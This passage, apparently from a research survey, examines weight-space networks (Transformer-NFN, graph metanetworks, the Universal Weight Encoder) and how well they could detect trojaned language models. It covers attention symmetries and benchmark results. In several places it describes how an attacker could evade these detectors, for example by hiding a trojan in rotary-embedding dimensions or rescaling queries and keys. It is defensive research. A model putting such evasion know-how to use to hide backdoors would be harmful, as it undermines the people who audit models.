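No reordering of heads turns one of these layers into the other, so by the theorem they compute different functions. Transformer-NFN must still give them the same score. It therefore has a false symmetry of the kind described earlier, even though it respects all the true symmetries of the attention layer.

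This could matter for detecting trojans, because an attacker might train one head to attend to a trigger word and write a signal that changes the answer. The suspicious feature would be the combination of the two products in that head, which Transformer-NFN can't isolate. A different design could isolate it by applying a small nonlinear network to each head's pair of products before summing over heads. This would preserve the general-linear symmetry because neither product depends on the head's basis.

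### Results on 125,000 small transformers

To train and test Transformer-NFN, Tran and colleagues built a model zoo of 62,756 transformers that classify handwritten digits from MNIST and 63,796 that sort news articles from AGNews into four topics. Each transformer has two blocks with two heads per block. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, initial weights, regularisation, dropout and share of the training data. They saved four checkpoints from each training run, so the zoo comes from about 31,600 runs.

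The task was to use the models' weights to rank them by test accuracy. The score is Kendall's τ, the number of model pairs in the correct order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

The baselines are a plain network on flattened weights, a network on summary statistics of each weight matrix (STATNN), and three methods that combine many decision trees. The last column gives results after Tran and colleagues expanded the AGNews training and test sets with a copy of each model that has reordered neurons and heads and new attention bases.

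| Method | MNIST, all | MNIST, above 80% accuracy | AGNews, all | AGNews, above 80% accuracy | AGNews, with rewritten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-NFN | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.912 |
| Plain network | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.830 |
| STATNN | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.872 | 0.799 |
| LightGBM | 0.858 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.820 | 0.785 |
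| Random forest | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.714 |

Transformer-NFN has the best score in every column, but its lead on the original models is small. On MNIST, its score of 0.905 means that it puts about 95% of pairs in the right order, compared with 94% for STATNN. Among the more accurate MNIST models, its lead over XGBoost is only 0.004. The weights again seem to contain clear signs of accuracy that much simpler methods can detect.

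The rewritten copies make a larger difference. Every baseline's score falls by about 0.05 or 0.06, even though its training data also contain rewritten models, while Transformer-NFN's score hardly changes. Drawing the entries of M and N from ranges up to 100 times wider gave similar results. The baselines probably have more difficulty with rewritten models than these scores show, because the test still includes the original models. The rewriting also changes only the transformer blocks, so the baselines can still use the final classifier.

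In ablations that used only parts of the input network, Transformer-NFN scored 0.902 on MNIST and 0.909 on AGNews with just the transformer blocks, almost as high as with the whole network. It scored 0.847 and 0.795 with only the final classifier, and 0.424 with only the MNIST embedding. The blocks contain both attention and feed-forward weights, and these tests don't separate the two, so attention could contribute little to the high scores.

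Size does not explain Transformer-NFN's lead. The version in the table has about 1.8 million parameters, twice as many as the plain network, but a version with 0.49 million still scored 0.907 on AGNews. Versions with 2.9 million and 38 million parameters both scored 0.913.

The baselines did not include a network with permutation symmetry alone, such as a neural functional adapted to transformers, so these experiments can't show how much of the improvement comes from the general-linear symmetry and how much from handling neuron and head order. Later work on graph-based encoders uses Transformer-NFN as a baseline.

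It is also uncertain whether a network that predicts accuracy from weights can detect trojans. Trojans usually leave accuracy intact, so a detector needs to find something other than the signs of good training. The zoo's models vary widely in accuracy and training settings, whereas clean and trojaned versions of the same model may differ much less.

### The missing residual connection

In the block that Tran and colleagues define, the attention layer's output goes through layer normalisation and directly into the feed-forward layer, whose output replaces the block's input. Standard transformers instead add each layer's output to the residual stream, and these additions change which permutations are valid.

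Without a residual connection, the columns of the attention output matrices can be permuted if the rows of the first feed-forward matrix are permuted the same way, and each block can use its own permutation. This fails with a residual stream because permuting the columns reorders the attention output but not the vector already in the stream. Suppose the stream contains (1, 0) and attention adds (2, 5), so the feed-forward layer should receive (3, 5). Swapping the two output columns changes the attention output to (5, 2) and the sum to (6, 2). Swapping the rows of the feed-forward matrix then has the same effect as giving the original matrix (2, 6) instead of (3, 5).

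A valid reordering of the stream must apply to the whole model. Wolanowsky and colleagues start with the columns of the embedding matrix and carry one permutation through every later layer. The rows of every matrix that reads from the stream and the columns of every matrix that writes to it must move together. Kozyra and Bronstein apply the same principle to other architectures by grouping the tensor axes that must share a permutation. GPT-2 Small therefore has one permutation of its 768 stream coordinates, which allows about 10^1884 orders. A separate permutation for the middle of each of its 12 blocks would allow about 10^22,600 orders, but almost all of them would change the function the model computes.

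On a standard transformer, Transformer-NFN would give the same score to some models that behave differently, because it ignores a reordering of the attention output within one block. It could also give different scores to equivalent models, because it has separate coefficients for each row of Q, K and V, and those rows would move if an attacker reordered the whole stream. This second problem is harmless when the models share an ancestor and nobody has shuffled them.

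Tran and colleagues describe the zoo's models as stacks of their own block, so the accuracy results don't show how serious these errors would be in practice. Correcting them requires a detector that treats the stream as one object shared by all the blocks.

Even that may not cover all of the stream's symmetries. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* describes earlier work showing that in models with RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation, the stream can also be rotated without changing the model's output. RMSNorm divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. Its learned scaling factors can be moved into the matrices that follow before rotating the stream. For a stream of width 768, the rotations have 294,528 continuous dimensions, and a permutation-equivariant detector covers none of them. Models with layer normalisation allow these rotations only after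 their weights are converted to a different form.

### Rotary position embeddings

Attention needs information about word order. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first block, which leaves the symmetries inside its heads unchanged. Most current language models instead use rotary position embeddings, which act inside the heads. They split the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair.

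If R(τ) is the combined rotation for two tokens τ positions apart, the query-key product at that distance becomes QR(τ)Kᵀ. At distance zero there is no rotation, so a valid change of basis must still replace Q by QM and K by K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. At other distances, the product becomes

QM R(τ) M⁻¹Kᵀ.

For this to equal QR(τ)Kᵀ at every distance τ in a head of full rank, M must commute with every rotation, meaning MR(τ) = R(τ)M.

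This rules out most matrices. M can't mix two pairs that turn at different speeds, because no nonzero 2 by 2 matrix can convert one rotation speed into the other at every distance. M therefore consists of separate 2 by 2 blocks along its diagonal. Within a pair, the only matrices that commute with rotations have the form

(a, −b)
(b, a),

which means a rotation combined with a change of scale. Each pair has two free numbers, a and b. A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so its query-key basis has 64 free dimensions instead of 4,096. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive the same result and note that the freedom is larger if several pairs turn at the same speed. The standard speeds are all different.

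To see the effect, suppose the single pair of coordinates in the small head from earlier turns by 90 degrees between neighbouring tokens. The table compares the original basis with the earlier matrix M and with a matrix of the permitted form.

| | Original basis | M = (2, 1), (1, 1) | M = (1, −1), (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query of the second token | (3, 1) | (7, 4) | (4, −2) |
| Key of the first token | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
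| Score without rotation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Score with rotation | −2 | −7 | −2 |

Rotary embeddings don't affect the values, so V and O keep all 4,096 dimensions of freedom. The total for a head of width 64 falls from 8,192 to 4,160. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that, under conditions similar to those of the original theorem, these changes of basis and permutations of the heads are the only symmetries of rotary attention.

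Transformer-NFN would therefore ignore too much in a rotary model. It uses QKᵀ, which gives the scores only at distance zero, so it can't distinguish the first two columns of the table even though their scores are −2 and −7. For each head of width 64, it would ignore 4,032 dimensions of change that generally alter the function. An attacker could in principle hide a trojan in these dimensions, for example by changing how strongly a head responds to a trigger several words back.

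A corrected detector could use the products QR(τ)Kᵀ at several distances. It doesn't need every distance, because any rotation of a pair of coordinates is a linear combination of the identity and a quarter turn, so two matrices per pair are enough. A head of width 64 would need 64 matrices instead of one, but each has rank at most 2 and can be stored compactly.

Ordinary weight statistics are still unreliable under the smaller symmetry. Each pair can still be rescaled independently, and Yao and colleagues show that this changes the lengths of keys and the angles between them. The norms and histograms of the query and key matrices therefore still depend on the basis.

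### When heads share keys and values

Many current language models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The symmetries of these heads are therefore not independent. If M changes the basis of the shared keys, every query matrix in the group must change by the same M. Likewise, if N changes the basis of the shared values, every output matrix in the group must undo N. Query heads can change places within their group, and whole groups can change places, but a head can't move to another group on its own.

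Consider a layer with 32 query heads of width 64 and rotary embeddings.

| | Separate keys and values | Eight groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Possible orders of the query heads | 32!, or about 2.6 × 10^35 | (4!)^8 × 8!, or about 4.4 × 10^15 |
| Continuous dimensions of freedom | 133,120 | 33,280 |

The theorems for ordinary heads show that this list is normally complete. Copying the shared matrices into every head that uses them turns the grouped layer into an ordinary one with the same function. All copies of the key matrix within a group must change in the same way, so the heads in that group must use the same M. The same argument applies to N. Extra symmetries can arise only in special cases, such as when two groups have keys that differ only by a change of basis.

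A detector can make the same copies and then compute the products for each query head as usual. This handles the grouping correctly for a whole-model score, but repeats the key and value weights four times in the example. If the detector instead stores each shared matrix once, its layers must use the same basis change M for all the query heads that share that matrix. If each query head could have its own M, the detector would treat models with different attention scores as equivalent.

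## Graph metanetworks for complete language models

Transformer-NFN needs new parameters for every architecture, and it does not treat the residual stream as one object that all the blocks share. Graph metanetworks address both problems. They turn the input network into a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge for each weight. They then process it with a graph neural network, which accepts graphs of any size. In October 2026, Wolanowsky and colleagues extended this approach to complete decoder-only language models, from the token embedding to the unembedding. They tested it on populations of small language models, none of which were trojaned.

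### From weights to a graph

*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) and *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues, 2024) developed the general method. In both designs, each edge stores a weight, and a residual connection becomes an edge with a fixed weight of 1. Kofinas and colleagues store each bias at its neuron, while Lim and colleagues give each layer an extra node whose edges hold the biases. According to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the graph should contain enough information to rebuild the original network. Sorted weights and histograms don't contain enough information to do this.

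A graph neural network works in rounds of message passing. In each round, node i collects a message from every neighbour j and updates its own value v:

vᵢ ← φ(vᵢ, Σⱼ ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ, eᵢⱼ)),

where eᵢⱼ is the value on the edge between them, and φ and ψ are small neural networks. A third small network updates each edge from its two endpoints. Every node uses the same φ and ψ, so the number of parameters doesn't depend on the input network's width or depth.

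The graph records which neurons connect and with what weights, but not which neuron comes first. In the small network with neurons A and B, suppose each hidden node sums the squares of its incoming weights. A gets 1 + 4 = 5 and B gets 9 + 1 = 10. The output node then multiplies each value by its connecting weight and adds the results to get 4·5 + 5·10 = 70. Listing B first gives the same total because it only reorders the two terms. If we swap only the incoming weights of A and B, the result is 4·10 + 5·5 = 65, so the method can still distinguish this network, which computes a different function, from the original.

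Kofinas and colleagues give each input and output node its own label because these nodes have a fixed order, while all hidden nodes in the same layer share a label. Without layer labels, a graph network would treat similar weights in different layers alike, as SRI's detectors did.

Lim and colleagues tested how well their method predicts an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. They used about 30,000 classifiers of five kinds, including vision transformers, with up to 87,658 parameters each. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

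| Training networks | Graph network | Network on flattened weights | Network on an unordered set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.975 | 0.957 | 0.562 |
| 1,500 | 0.918 | 0.810 | 0.126 |
| Narrow ones only, tested on wider ones | 0.768 | −0.134 | 0.128 |

With plenty of training data, representing the weights as a graph helps little compared with flattening them. The advantage grows with fewer training networks and is largest on networks wider than any in the training set. A trojan detector is likely to have few training networks and to be used on wider ones.

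Kofinas and colleagues also run the input network on learned inputs, called probes, and store the resulting activations at the graph's nodes. On the stored-digit task where DWSNets scored 85.7%, their best design scored 92.4% without probes and 97.3% with 64 of them. A detector with probes would combine weight analysis with the tuned queries that Xu and colleagues used for trojan detection, so it would no longer rely on weights alone.

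### Errors in the first attention graphs

The two papers encode attention in essentially the same way. Each coordinate of each head has one node, and the edge from a stream coordinate to that node holds a query weight, a key weight and a value weight. The graph does not show which coordinates belong to the same head.

This creates a false symmetry. Suppose the two coordinates of head 1 contribute 3 and 2 to an attention score, and those of head 2 contribute 4 and 2, so the scores are 5 and 6. Swapping the second coordinate of head 1 with the first coordinate of head 2 changes the scores to 7 and 4 but leaves the graph the same.

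The encoding also misses real symmetries. One node represents a query, a key and a value coordinate at once, so all three must be permuted together. In the model itself, a head's query and key coordinates can be permuted independently of its value coordinates without changing the function. For one attention layer of GPT-2 Small, the encoding treats about 10^1884 orderings as equivalent, but only about 10^1078 of them preserve the function. In total, about 10^2147 permutations preserve it.

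Lim and colleagues proved that the symmetries of a graph preserve the network's function, but only for graphs with a separate edge for every use of a weight. Attention applies the same weights to every token, so in practice they used a smaller graph with one edge per weight, which the proof doesn't cover. They suggested labelling each node with the number of its head. This would prevent nodes from being exchanged between heads, but reordering whole heads would then change the graph.

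*Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) corrected both errors. It added an unnumbered node for each head, connected to that head's coordinates, and gave the query-key coordinates and the value coordinates separate nodes. The purpose was to speed up training. Every 1,000 steps, a graph network predicts a model's future weights from its recent ones, so that training can skip steps. The table gives the average reduction in the steps needed to reach a target performance, calculated from the paper's results for each task.

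| Method | Five image tasks | Four language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected graph | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Earlier graph | 46.2% | 25.8% |
| Each weight predicted separately | 38.5% | 41.4% |

The two graphs did almost equally well on the image models, which have no attention layers. On the language models, the earlier graph did worse than a method that ignored connections. Assuming the wrong symmetry can therefore be worse than assuming none, at least when the task is to predict individual weights.

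*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) divides an attention layer into three time steps so that message passing imitates the layer's calculation. It uses this encoding to predict how well transformers generalise.

### The symmetries of a whole language model

Wolanowsky and colleagues list five kinds of change that preserve what a decoder-only language model computes.

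| Change | Weights that change together |
|---|---|
| Reorder the vocabulary | Rows of the embedding matrix, columns of the unembedding matrix |
| Reorder the residual stream | Every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the scale and shift of every normalisation layer |
| Reorder a block's feed-forward neurons | Columns of its first matrix, rows of its second |
| Reorder a block's heads | All four matrices of each head |
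| Change the basis inside a head | Queries with keys, values with outputs |

For a model with V tokens, stream width d, H heads per block and f feed-forward neurons per block, the symmetry group is

S_V × S_d × ∏ [(GL(dₖ) × GL(dᵥ)) ≀ S_H × S_f],

with one factor in the product for each block. Sₙ stands for the reorderings of n items and GL(n) for the invertible n by n matrices. The symbol ≀ means that every head has its own pair of basis changes and the heads can also change places. The stream's S_d appears only once because all the blocks share it.

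Unlike the other changes, reordering the vocabulary preserves the function only if the token numbers are reassigned too. If "cat" and "dog" exchange rows in the embedding and columns in the unembedding, but the tokenizer (the program that turns text into token numbers) stays the same, the model will treat "cat" as it used to treat "dog". Models fine-tuned from one ancestor normally share a tokenizer, so a detector could use the identity of each token. Knyazev and colleagues label the tokens in this case.

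It isn't clear whether a trojan detector should treat tokens as interchangeable. A detector that does may recognise the effect of a trigger word that was not in its training set, since it can't memorise particular words. But it can't learn that some words are more likely triggers than others, or that a certain change is normal for a comma and suspicious for a rare name.

### Coupling edges and head nodes

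The graph begins with one node per token and one per coordinate of the residual stream, and the edges between them hold the embedding matrix. Each attention or feed-forward layer writes to a new copy of the stream nodes. A coupling edge, which holds no weight, connects each stream node to its counterpart in the next copy.

The coupling edges ensure that the same permutation applies to every copy of the stream. Swapping coordinates 1 and 2 in one copy but not in the next changes the graph, because the coupling edges then connect 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. If the swap happens in every copy, the edges still connect matching nodes. Another set of coupling edges connects the token nodes of the embedding to those of the unembedding.

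Wolanowsky and colleagues built two versions of the attention part. The full version, GMT-GL, gives each head its own copy of the stream nodes. The edges into this copy hold the query-key product QKᵀ, and the edges out of it hold the value-output product VO. Neither product depends on the head's basis, so the graph has the general-linear symmetry. Each head also has a head node that connects to all the nodes in its copy. Without this node, a permutation could swap coordinate 5 of one head with coordinate 5 of another, leaving the other coordinates in place.

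This design preserves which query-key product belongs with which value-output product, information that Transformer-NFN loses. In the earlier example with a stream of width 1, one head had a query-key product of 2 and a value-output product of 3, and the other had 5 and 7. In the graph, the edges with 2 and 3 meet at one node, and the edges with 5 and 7 meet at another. If the heads exchange their query-key products, 3 is paired with 5 instead of 2, and message passing can use the difference.

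The permutation version, GMT-P, keeps the four matrices separate. The path through a head runs from the stream to a set of query-key nodes, then to the head's copy of the stream, then to a set of value nodes and back to the stream. The edges on this path hold Q, Kᵀ, V and O. GMT-P needs no head nodes, because the weight edges already connect each head's nodes to one another and not to those of other heads. It respects every reordering of a head's coordinates but no other change of basis.

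### When two graphs match

Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one can make all its edges and features identical to the other's. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two models of the same architecture have isomorphic graphs exactly when some combination of the listed symmetries turns one model's weights into the other's. For GMT-P, the only allowed basis changes are permutations. For GMT-GL, the theorem requires each head's matrices to have full rank, as does the theorem for single attention layers.

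The proof first removes the weights, so that all models of one architecture have the same graph. The coupling edges and head nodes rule out every rearrangement of this graph except the permutations in the table. Restoring the weights then shows how each permutation acts on the rows and columns of every matrix. For GMT-GL, the last step is that two heads with the same products can differ only by a change of basis.

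By the theorem, the graph loses only the choice between equivalent weights, but a graph neural network can't necessarily use everything the graph contains. Ordinary message passing can't distinguish the two groups of connections from the ring in the earlier example when all the other features are uniform. Such exact ties should be rare in trained models.

The number of rounds is a more practical limit. The network in the experiments has three, so a node receives information from at most three edges away. The stream passes through two coupling edges per block. A head in the first block and a neuron in the sixth are therefore too far apart for the network to combine information about them before pooling. If a trojan used one block to recognise the trigger and a much later one to change the answer, the detector would have to identify it from the separate parts.

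### The cost of exact symmetry

In a model with a stream of width 768 and heads of width 64, a head's query and key matrices contain 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights. Their product is a 768 by 768 matrix, so GMT-GL needs 589,824 edges to represent it, six times the number of weights. Most of these edges are redundant, because a matrix of this size and rank 64 has only 94,208 independent numbers. The value-output product is just as large. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, GMT-GL would need about 170 million edges for the attention weights, compared with 28 million in GMT-P.

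If the heads divide the stream evenly, the ratio of attention edges to weights is half the number of heads. The models in the experiments had one, two or four heads per block, so GMT-GL had at most twice as many attention edges as weights. With 32 heads per block, it would have 16 times as many attention edges as weights.

GMT-GL also can't identify which individual weight is suspicious, because its attention edges hold entries of matrix products. GMT-P has one edge for each weight, so it can make a prediction for every weight.

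### Symmetries outside the theorem

Wolanowsky and colleagues point out that their symmetry group is incomplete. Doubling one coordinate's scale and shift in a normalisation layer, and halving the corresponding rows of the matrices applied to its output, changes the model's graph but not its behaviour. Some feed-forward nonlinearities allow similar changes of scale or sign. Wolanowsky and colleagues suggest removing this freedom by first converting every model to a standard form, for example by moving the scales into the next matrices.

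Neither version covers the rotations of the whole stream that RMSNorm allows, because a rotation mixes the coordinates instead of reordering them.

Rotary position embeddings cause the opposite problem because the attention formula behind both graphs omits them. GMT-GL also uses QKᵀ, so it would ignore the same changes as Transformer-NFN. GMT-P would treat query-key coordinates that rotate at different speeds as interchangeable. Labeling each coordinate with its rotation speed and its place in its pair would fix this in GMT-P. Most current language models use rotary embeddings, so the theorem fits them less well than it fits models like GPT-2.

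### Predicting what a model was trained on

The first experiment used 3,000 language models with 91,000 to 150,000 parameters. Wolanowsky and colleagues trained each one from its own random starting weights on a mixture of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. They drew the proportions at random, with all mixtures equally likely, and kept the total amount of text constant. The task was to recover the three proportions from the trained weights.

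The table gives the mean absolute error and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted proportions are from the true ones. Lower is better for both. The first row is the expected result of always predicting one third for each corpus, calculated from the distribution used to draw the proportions.

| Method | KL divergence | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always one third each | 0.265 | 0.198 |
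| Network on an unordered set of weights | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Plain network on flattened weights | 0.264 | 0.195 |
| Plain network with rewritten copies | 0.272 | 0.199 |
| Earlier graph | 0.170 | 0.144 |
| GMT-P | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| GMT-GL | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The three methods without a graph learned almost nothing. The earlier graph accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement in KL divergence, and the corrected graph accounted for the rest. Adding the general-linear symmetry did not measurably improve the result further.

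Part of the gap between the earlier graph and GMT could come from the token embedding, which the earlier graph leaves out. Removing the embedding and unembedding from every method's input made all the results worse, but GMT kept a clear lead at every training-set size. The earlier graph also stopped improving with more data.

Transformer-NFN accepts only one architecture, so Wolanowsky and colleagues compared it with GMT on 500 models of the same shape. Transformer-NFN had a KL divergence of 0.294, worse than the constant answer, while both versions of GMT scored 0.204. One likely reason is that Transformer-NFN relies on a fixed order of the stream coordinates, which these models don't share. The comparison may understate its ability, because the tested version had a single equivariant layer with one channel.

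### Detecting fine-tuning

For the second experiment, Wolanowsky and colleagues trained 4,000 larger models, each with six blocks and 3.8 to 5.1 million parameters, on Shakespeare. They then fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia with low-rank adapters of rank 4. Each block has four matrices that an adapter can change, and each matrix had a 50% chance of receiving one. After fine-tuning, they added the adapters to the weights so that the fine-tuned models had the same format as the others. The task was to identify the fine-tuned models.

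| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network on an unordered set of weights | 0.578 | 50.0% |
| Plain network on flattened weights | 0.624 | 50.0% |
| Plain network with rewritten copies | 0.589 | 50.0% |
| Earlier graph | 0.936 | 83.7% |
| GMT-P | 0.950 | 84.8% |
| GMT-GL | 0.956 | 86.1% |

Most of the gain again comes from using a graph. The earlier graph raises the AUC by 0.31 over the best method without one, the corrected permutations add 0.014, and the general-linear symmetry adds 0.006. The last two gains look larger when measured by errors, as the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order falls from 6.4% to about 5% and then to 4.4%. However, the researchers report no repeated runs for this task. If the test set had 800 models, for instance, sampling error alone would be about 0.008 for each AUC, so the difference between the two versions of GMT could be chance. GMT-GL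 also trained for at most 130 passes through the data, compared with 400 for the other methods, because its graphs were large.

Exact symmetry may add so little partly because ordinary training gives different models similar kinds of bases. A permutation-only network can learn what typical query and key weights look like, even though every head has a different basis. An attacker can choose a far less typical basis, for example by multiplying the queries by 100 and dividing the keys by 100. GMT-GL would give the same score, apart from rounding, while GMT-P would receive weights unlike any in its training data. Wolanowsky and colleagues didn't test models rewritten this way, so the experiment measures the value of the symmetry only when nobody is trying to evade the detector.

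The baselines are also weak. Wolanowsky and colleagues did not compare GMT with a classifier on fixed statistics, such as the singular values of each matrix, or with a linear classifier on sorted weights. A rank-4 adapter may leave a few unusually large singular values in the matrices it changes, so a random forest given each matrix's singular values might detect it well. In TrojAI, ICSI's fixed statistics did much better than SRI's learned symmetric network on the PDF classifiers. The unordered-set baseline for GMT pools the weights of all the matrices, which discards far more information than sorting each matrix separately. The results therefore show that a graph is much better than unstructured weights, but not that it is better than good order-free features.

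### Finding the changed weights

The third task was to mark which weights the fine-tuning had changed, which GMT-GL can't do.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network on an unordered set of weights | 0.550 | 75.9% |
| Plain network on flattened weights | 0.561 | 75.9% |
| Plain network with rewritten copies | 0.780 | 75.9% |
| Earlier graph | 0.974 | 90.4% |
| GMT-P | 0.993 | 95.2% |

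The methods without a graph were no more accurate than marking every weight as unchanged, which would be about 76% accurate. GMT-P halved the error rate of the earlier graph. The corrected permutations made a clearer difference here than in whole-model detection, as they did when Knyazev and colleagues predicted future weights.

The task is easier than it sounds, though, because an adapter changes nearly every weight in its matrix, so all the weights in a matrix have the same label. For each model, the network has to classify about 24 whole matrices, with thousands of weights as evidence for each. An attacker who edits only a few neurons would leave much less evidence, and the experiment doesn't show whether GMT-P could detect those edits.

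### Rewritten copies as an alternative

In all three tasks, the plain network with rewritten copies received a new equivalent version of each training model on every pass through the data, made with reorderings and basis changes drawn at random from the full symmetry group. Using these copies slightly worsened both whole-model results but raised the AUC for individual weights from 0.56 to 0.78.

Lim and colleagues report similarly mixed results on networks that store images. With reordered copies, a plain network's error fell from 0.031 to 0.029 for increasing an image's contrast but stayed at about 0.31 for thickening a digit. The graph network's errors on these tasks were 0.020 and 0.060.

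Reordered copies helped much more in Atkinson's experiment, which used 60,000 models. The plain network for fine-tuning detection had roughly 640 million parameters in its first layer but was trained on fewer than 4,000 models. The graph networks had at most 350,000 parameters. Augmenting with reordered copies may need far more models than a defender can train.

### From benign fine-tuning to trojans

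Fine-tuning detection resembles trojan detection in some respects. The change is spread across a transformer's weights, the detector has no inputs to test, and an attacker could plant a trojan with the same kind of adapter. The models also come from different starting weights, so a shared neuron order can't explain the result, though it may explain the result of Huster and colleagues' unsorted classifier.

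However, the label in the experiment is whether a model was fine-tuned, not whether it contains a trojan. Clean models are often fine-tuned too, for example to follow instructions or work in another language. Suppose a defender checks 50 clean and 50 trojaned models, all fine-tuned with similar adapters, using a detector that recognises 86% of fine-tuned models. It would flag about 43 in each group, so its AUC for detecting trojans would be close to 0.5, however well it recognised fine-tuning.

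A trojan may also leave a much weaker trace than the change from Shakespeare to Wikipedia, which affects nearly every prediction a model makes. Poisoned fine-tuning may use the same text as clean fine-tuning apart from a small share of altered examples. The detector then has to find the effect of those examples within a much larger change that clean and trojaned models share.

Detecting any fine-tuning would be useful for checking a supplier's claim that a model is an untouched original. But if the original is public and nobody has reordered the neurons, subtracting its weights from the suspect model's weights directly shows which ones changed, if any. A graph network would be more useful when the original isn't available or the attacker has rewritten the weights. An investigator could then use GMT-P's map of changed matrices to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the change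 is malicious.

To test trojan detection directly, researchers could fine-tune every model in a population on the same ordinary text with the same kind of adapter, adding poisoned examples for half of the models. The test models would need triggers that the training models didn't have, and some would need reordered neurons and new attention bases. The 4,000 base models that Wolanowsky and colleagues already have, which come from different starting weights, would be suitable for this.

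## The Universal Weight Encoder and the cost of larger models

Processing a graph with a node for every neuron takes much more computation as models grow. For the twelve blocks of GPT-2 Small, this graph has about 84,000 nodes, so attention between all of them would involve about 7 billion pairs. Message passing between neighbours takes less computation but needs many rounds to connect distant blocks. Kozyra and Bronstein use a much smaller graph, with one node for each set of coordinates that must be reordered together. Their Universal Weight Encoder runs on this graph and can process the complete weights of a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters on one GPU. They tested it on predicting how well models perform, and none of their input networks contained trojans.

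### One node per set of coordinates

Kozyra and Bronstein call each of these sets an interface. In the small network with neurons A and B, the two neurons form one interface, because swapping them requires changing both weight matrices. Each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication or an addition, is a module that connects interfaces. A weight matrix's rows belong to one interface and its columns to another.

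The number of interfaces in a transformer follows from the permutations it allows:

- The residual stream is one interface, shared by all the blocks.
- Each head has one interface for its query and key coordinates, which must move together, and another for its value coordinates.
- Each block has one interface for its feed-forward neurons.

With L blocks and h heads per block, the total is

1 + L(2h + 1).

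GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, which gives 1 + 12 × 25 = 301 interfaces. These contain 768 stream coordinates, plus 1,536 attention coordinates and 3,072 feed-forward neurons per block, for a total of 768 + 12 × 4,608 = 56,064 coordinates.

| Model | Parameters | Interfaces | Coordinates in them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 12 | 2,880 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 301 | 56,064 |
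| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 793 | 148,480 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2,449 | 462,400 |

Attention between 301 interfaces involves only about 90,000 pairs, so every part of the model can exchange information with every other part in one step.

The interface graph covers reorderings of coordinates and heads but no other changes of basis, unlike the larger of the two graphs that Wolanowsky and colleagues built. It also keeps the vocabulary in a fixed order and labels each token by its number.

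### How the compiler finds the sets

Universal neural functionals need a user to say which axes permute together. Kozyra and Bronstein wrote a compiler that works this out from a model's PyTorch code. It traces the operations that the model performs on an example input, without looking at the values of the weights, and turns each operation into constraints of three kinds:

- A glue requires two sets of coordinates to use the same permutation. Adding two vectors, for example, glues them to each other and to the result.
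- A split forbids coordinates to cross a boundary, such as the boundary between two heads.
- A fixed axis allows no reordering at all. The model's inputs and outputs are fixed.

Suppose a model concatenates a vector of two coordinates and a vector of three, then adds the result to a third vector of five coordinates. The concatenation creates a split after the second coordinate. The addition glues the concatenated vector to the third one, so the third vector must have the same split. Its five coordinates therefore have 2! × 3! = 12 valid orders instead of 5! = 120. The compiler carries splits through glues until no new splits appear, then groups the pieces that must move together into interfaces.

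In a transformer, every addition to the residual stream glues the stream before it to the stream after it, so the whole stream becomes one interface. Attention glues each head's queries to its keys and splits the heads from one another. The compiler uses a separate rule for swapping whole heads. The rows and columns of an ordinary weight matrix can permute independently, so the matrix does not glue them together.

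Kozyra and Bronstein prove that the compiler finds exactly the permutations its constraints allow, and that these preserve the model's function if the rule for each operation is correct. In their numerical check on an attention layer with two heads of width 4, all 4,000 randomly chosen permutations from the compiler's group left the output unchanged. The same test confirmed that the older graph encoding by Kofinas and colleagues allows permutations that change the output.

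### The four passes of an encoder layer

The encoder stores a short vector for each weight and a longer one for each coordinate. The experiments on trained transformers used 16 or 32 numbers per weight and 32 or 256 per coordinate. Each encoder layer updates these vectors in four passes.

1. **Interface pass.** The encoder averages over the coordinates of each interface to get a summary. Interfaces that share an operation exchange messages, and then all the summaries attend to one another. Every coordinate in an interface receives the same update.
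2. **Delivery.** Each weight receives information from the two coordinates it connects.
3. **Module pass.** Each weight's vector changes according to its own value, its row's average and its column's average. This resembles the four-parameter layer, but without the overall mean and with a nonlinearity.
4. **Emission.** Each coordinate averages the vectors of the weights attached to it and updates its own vector.

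Each pass uses only averages and operations shared by all coordinates, so the layer is equivariant. The number of parameters in the encoder doesn't depend on the size of the input network.

In this design, every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream connects to the same stream coordinates, so a neuron in the first block is two steps from a neuron in the last. In the graph of Wolanowsky and colleagues, the path between them gets longer with depth.

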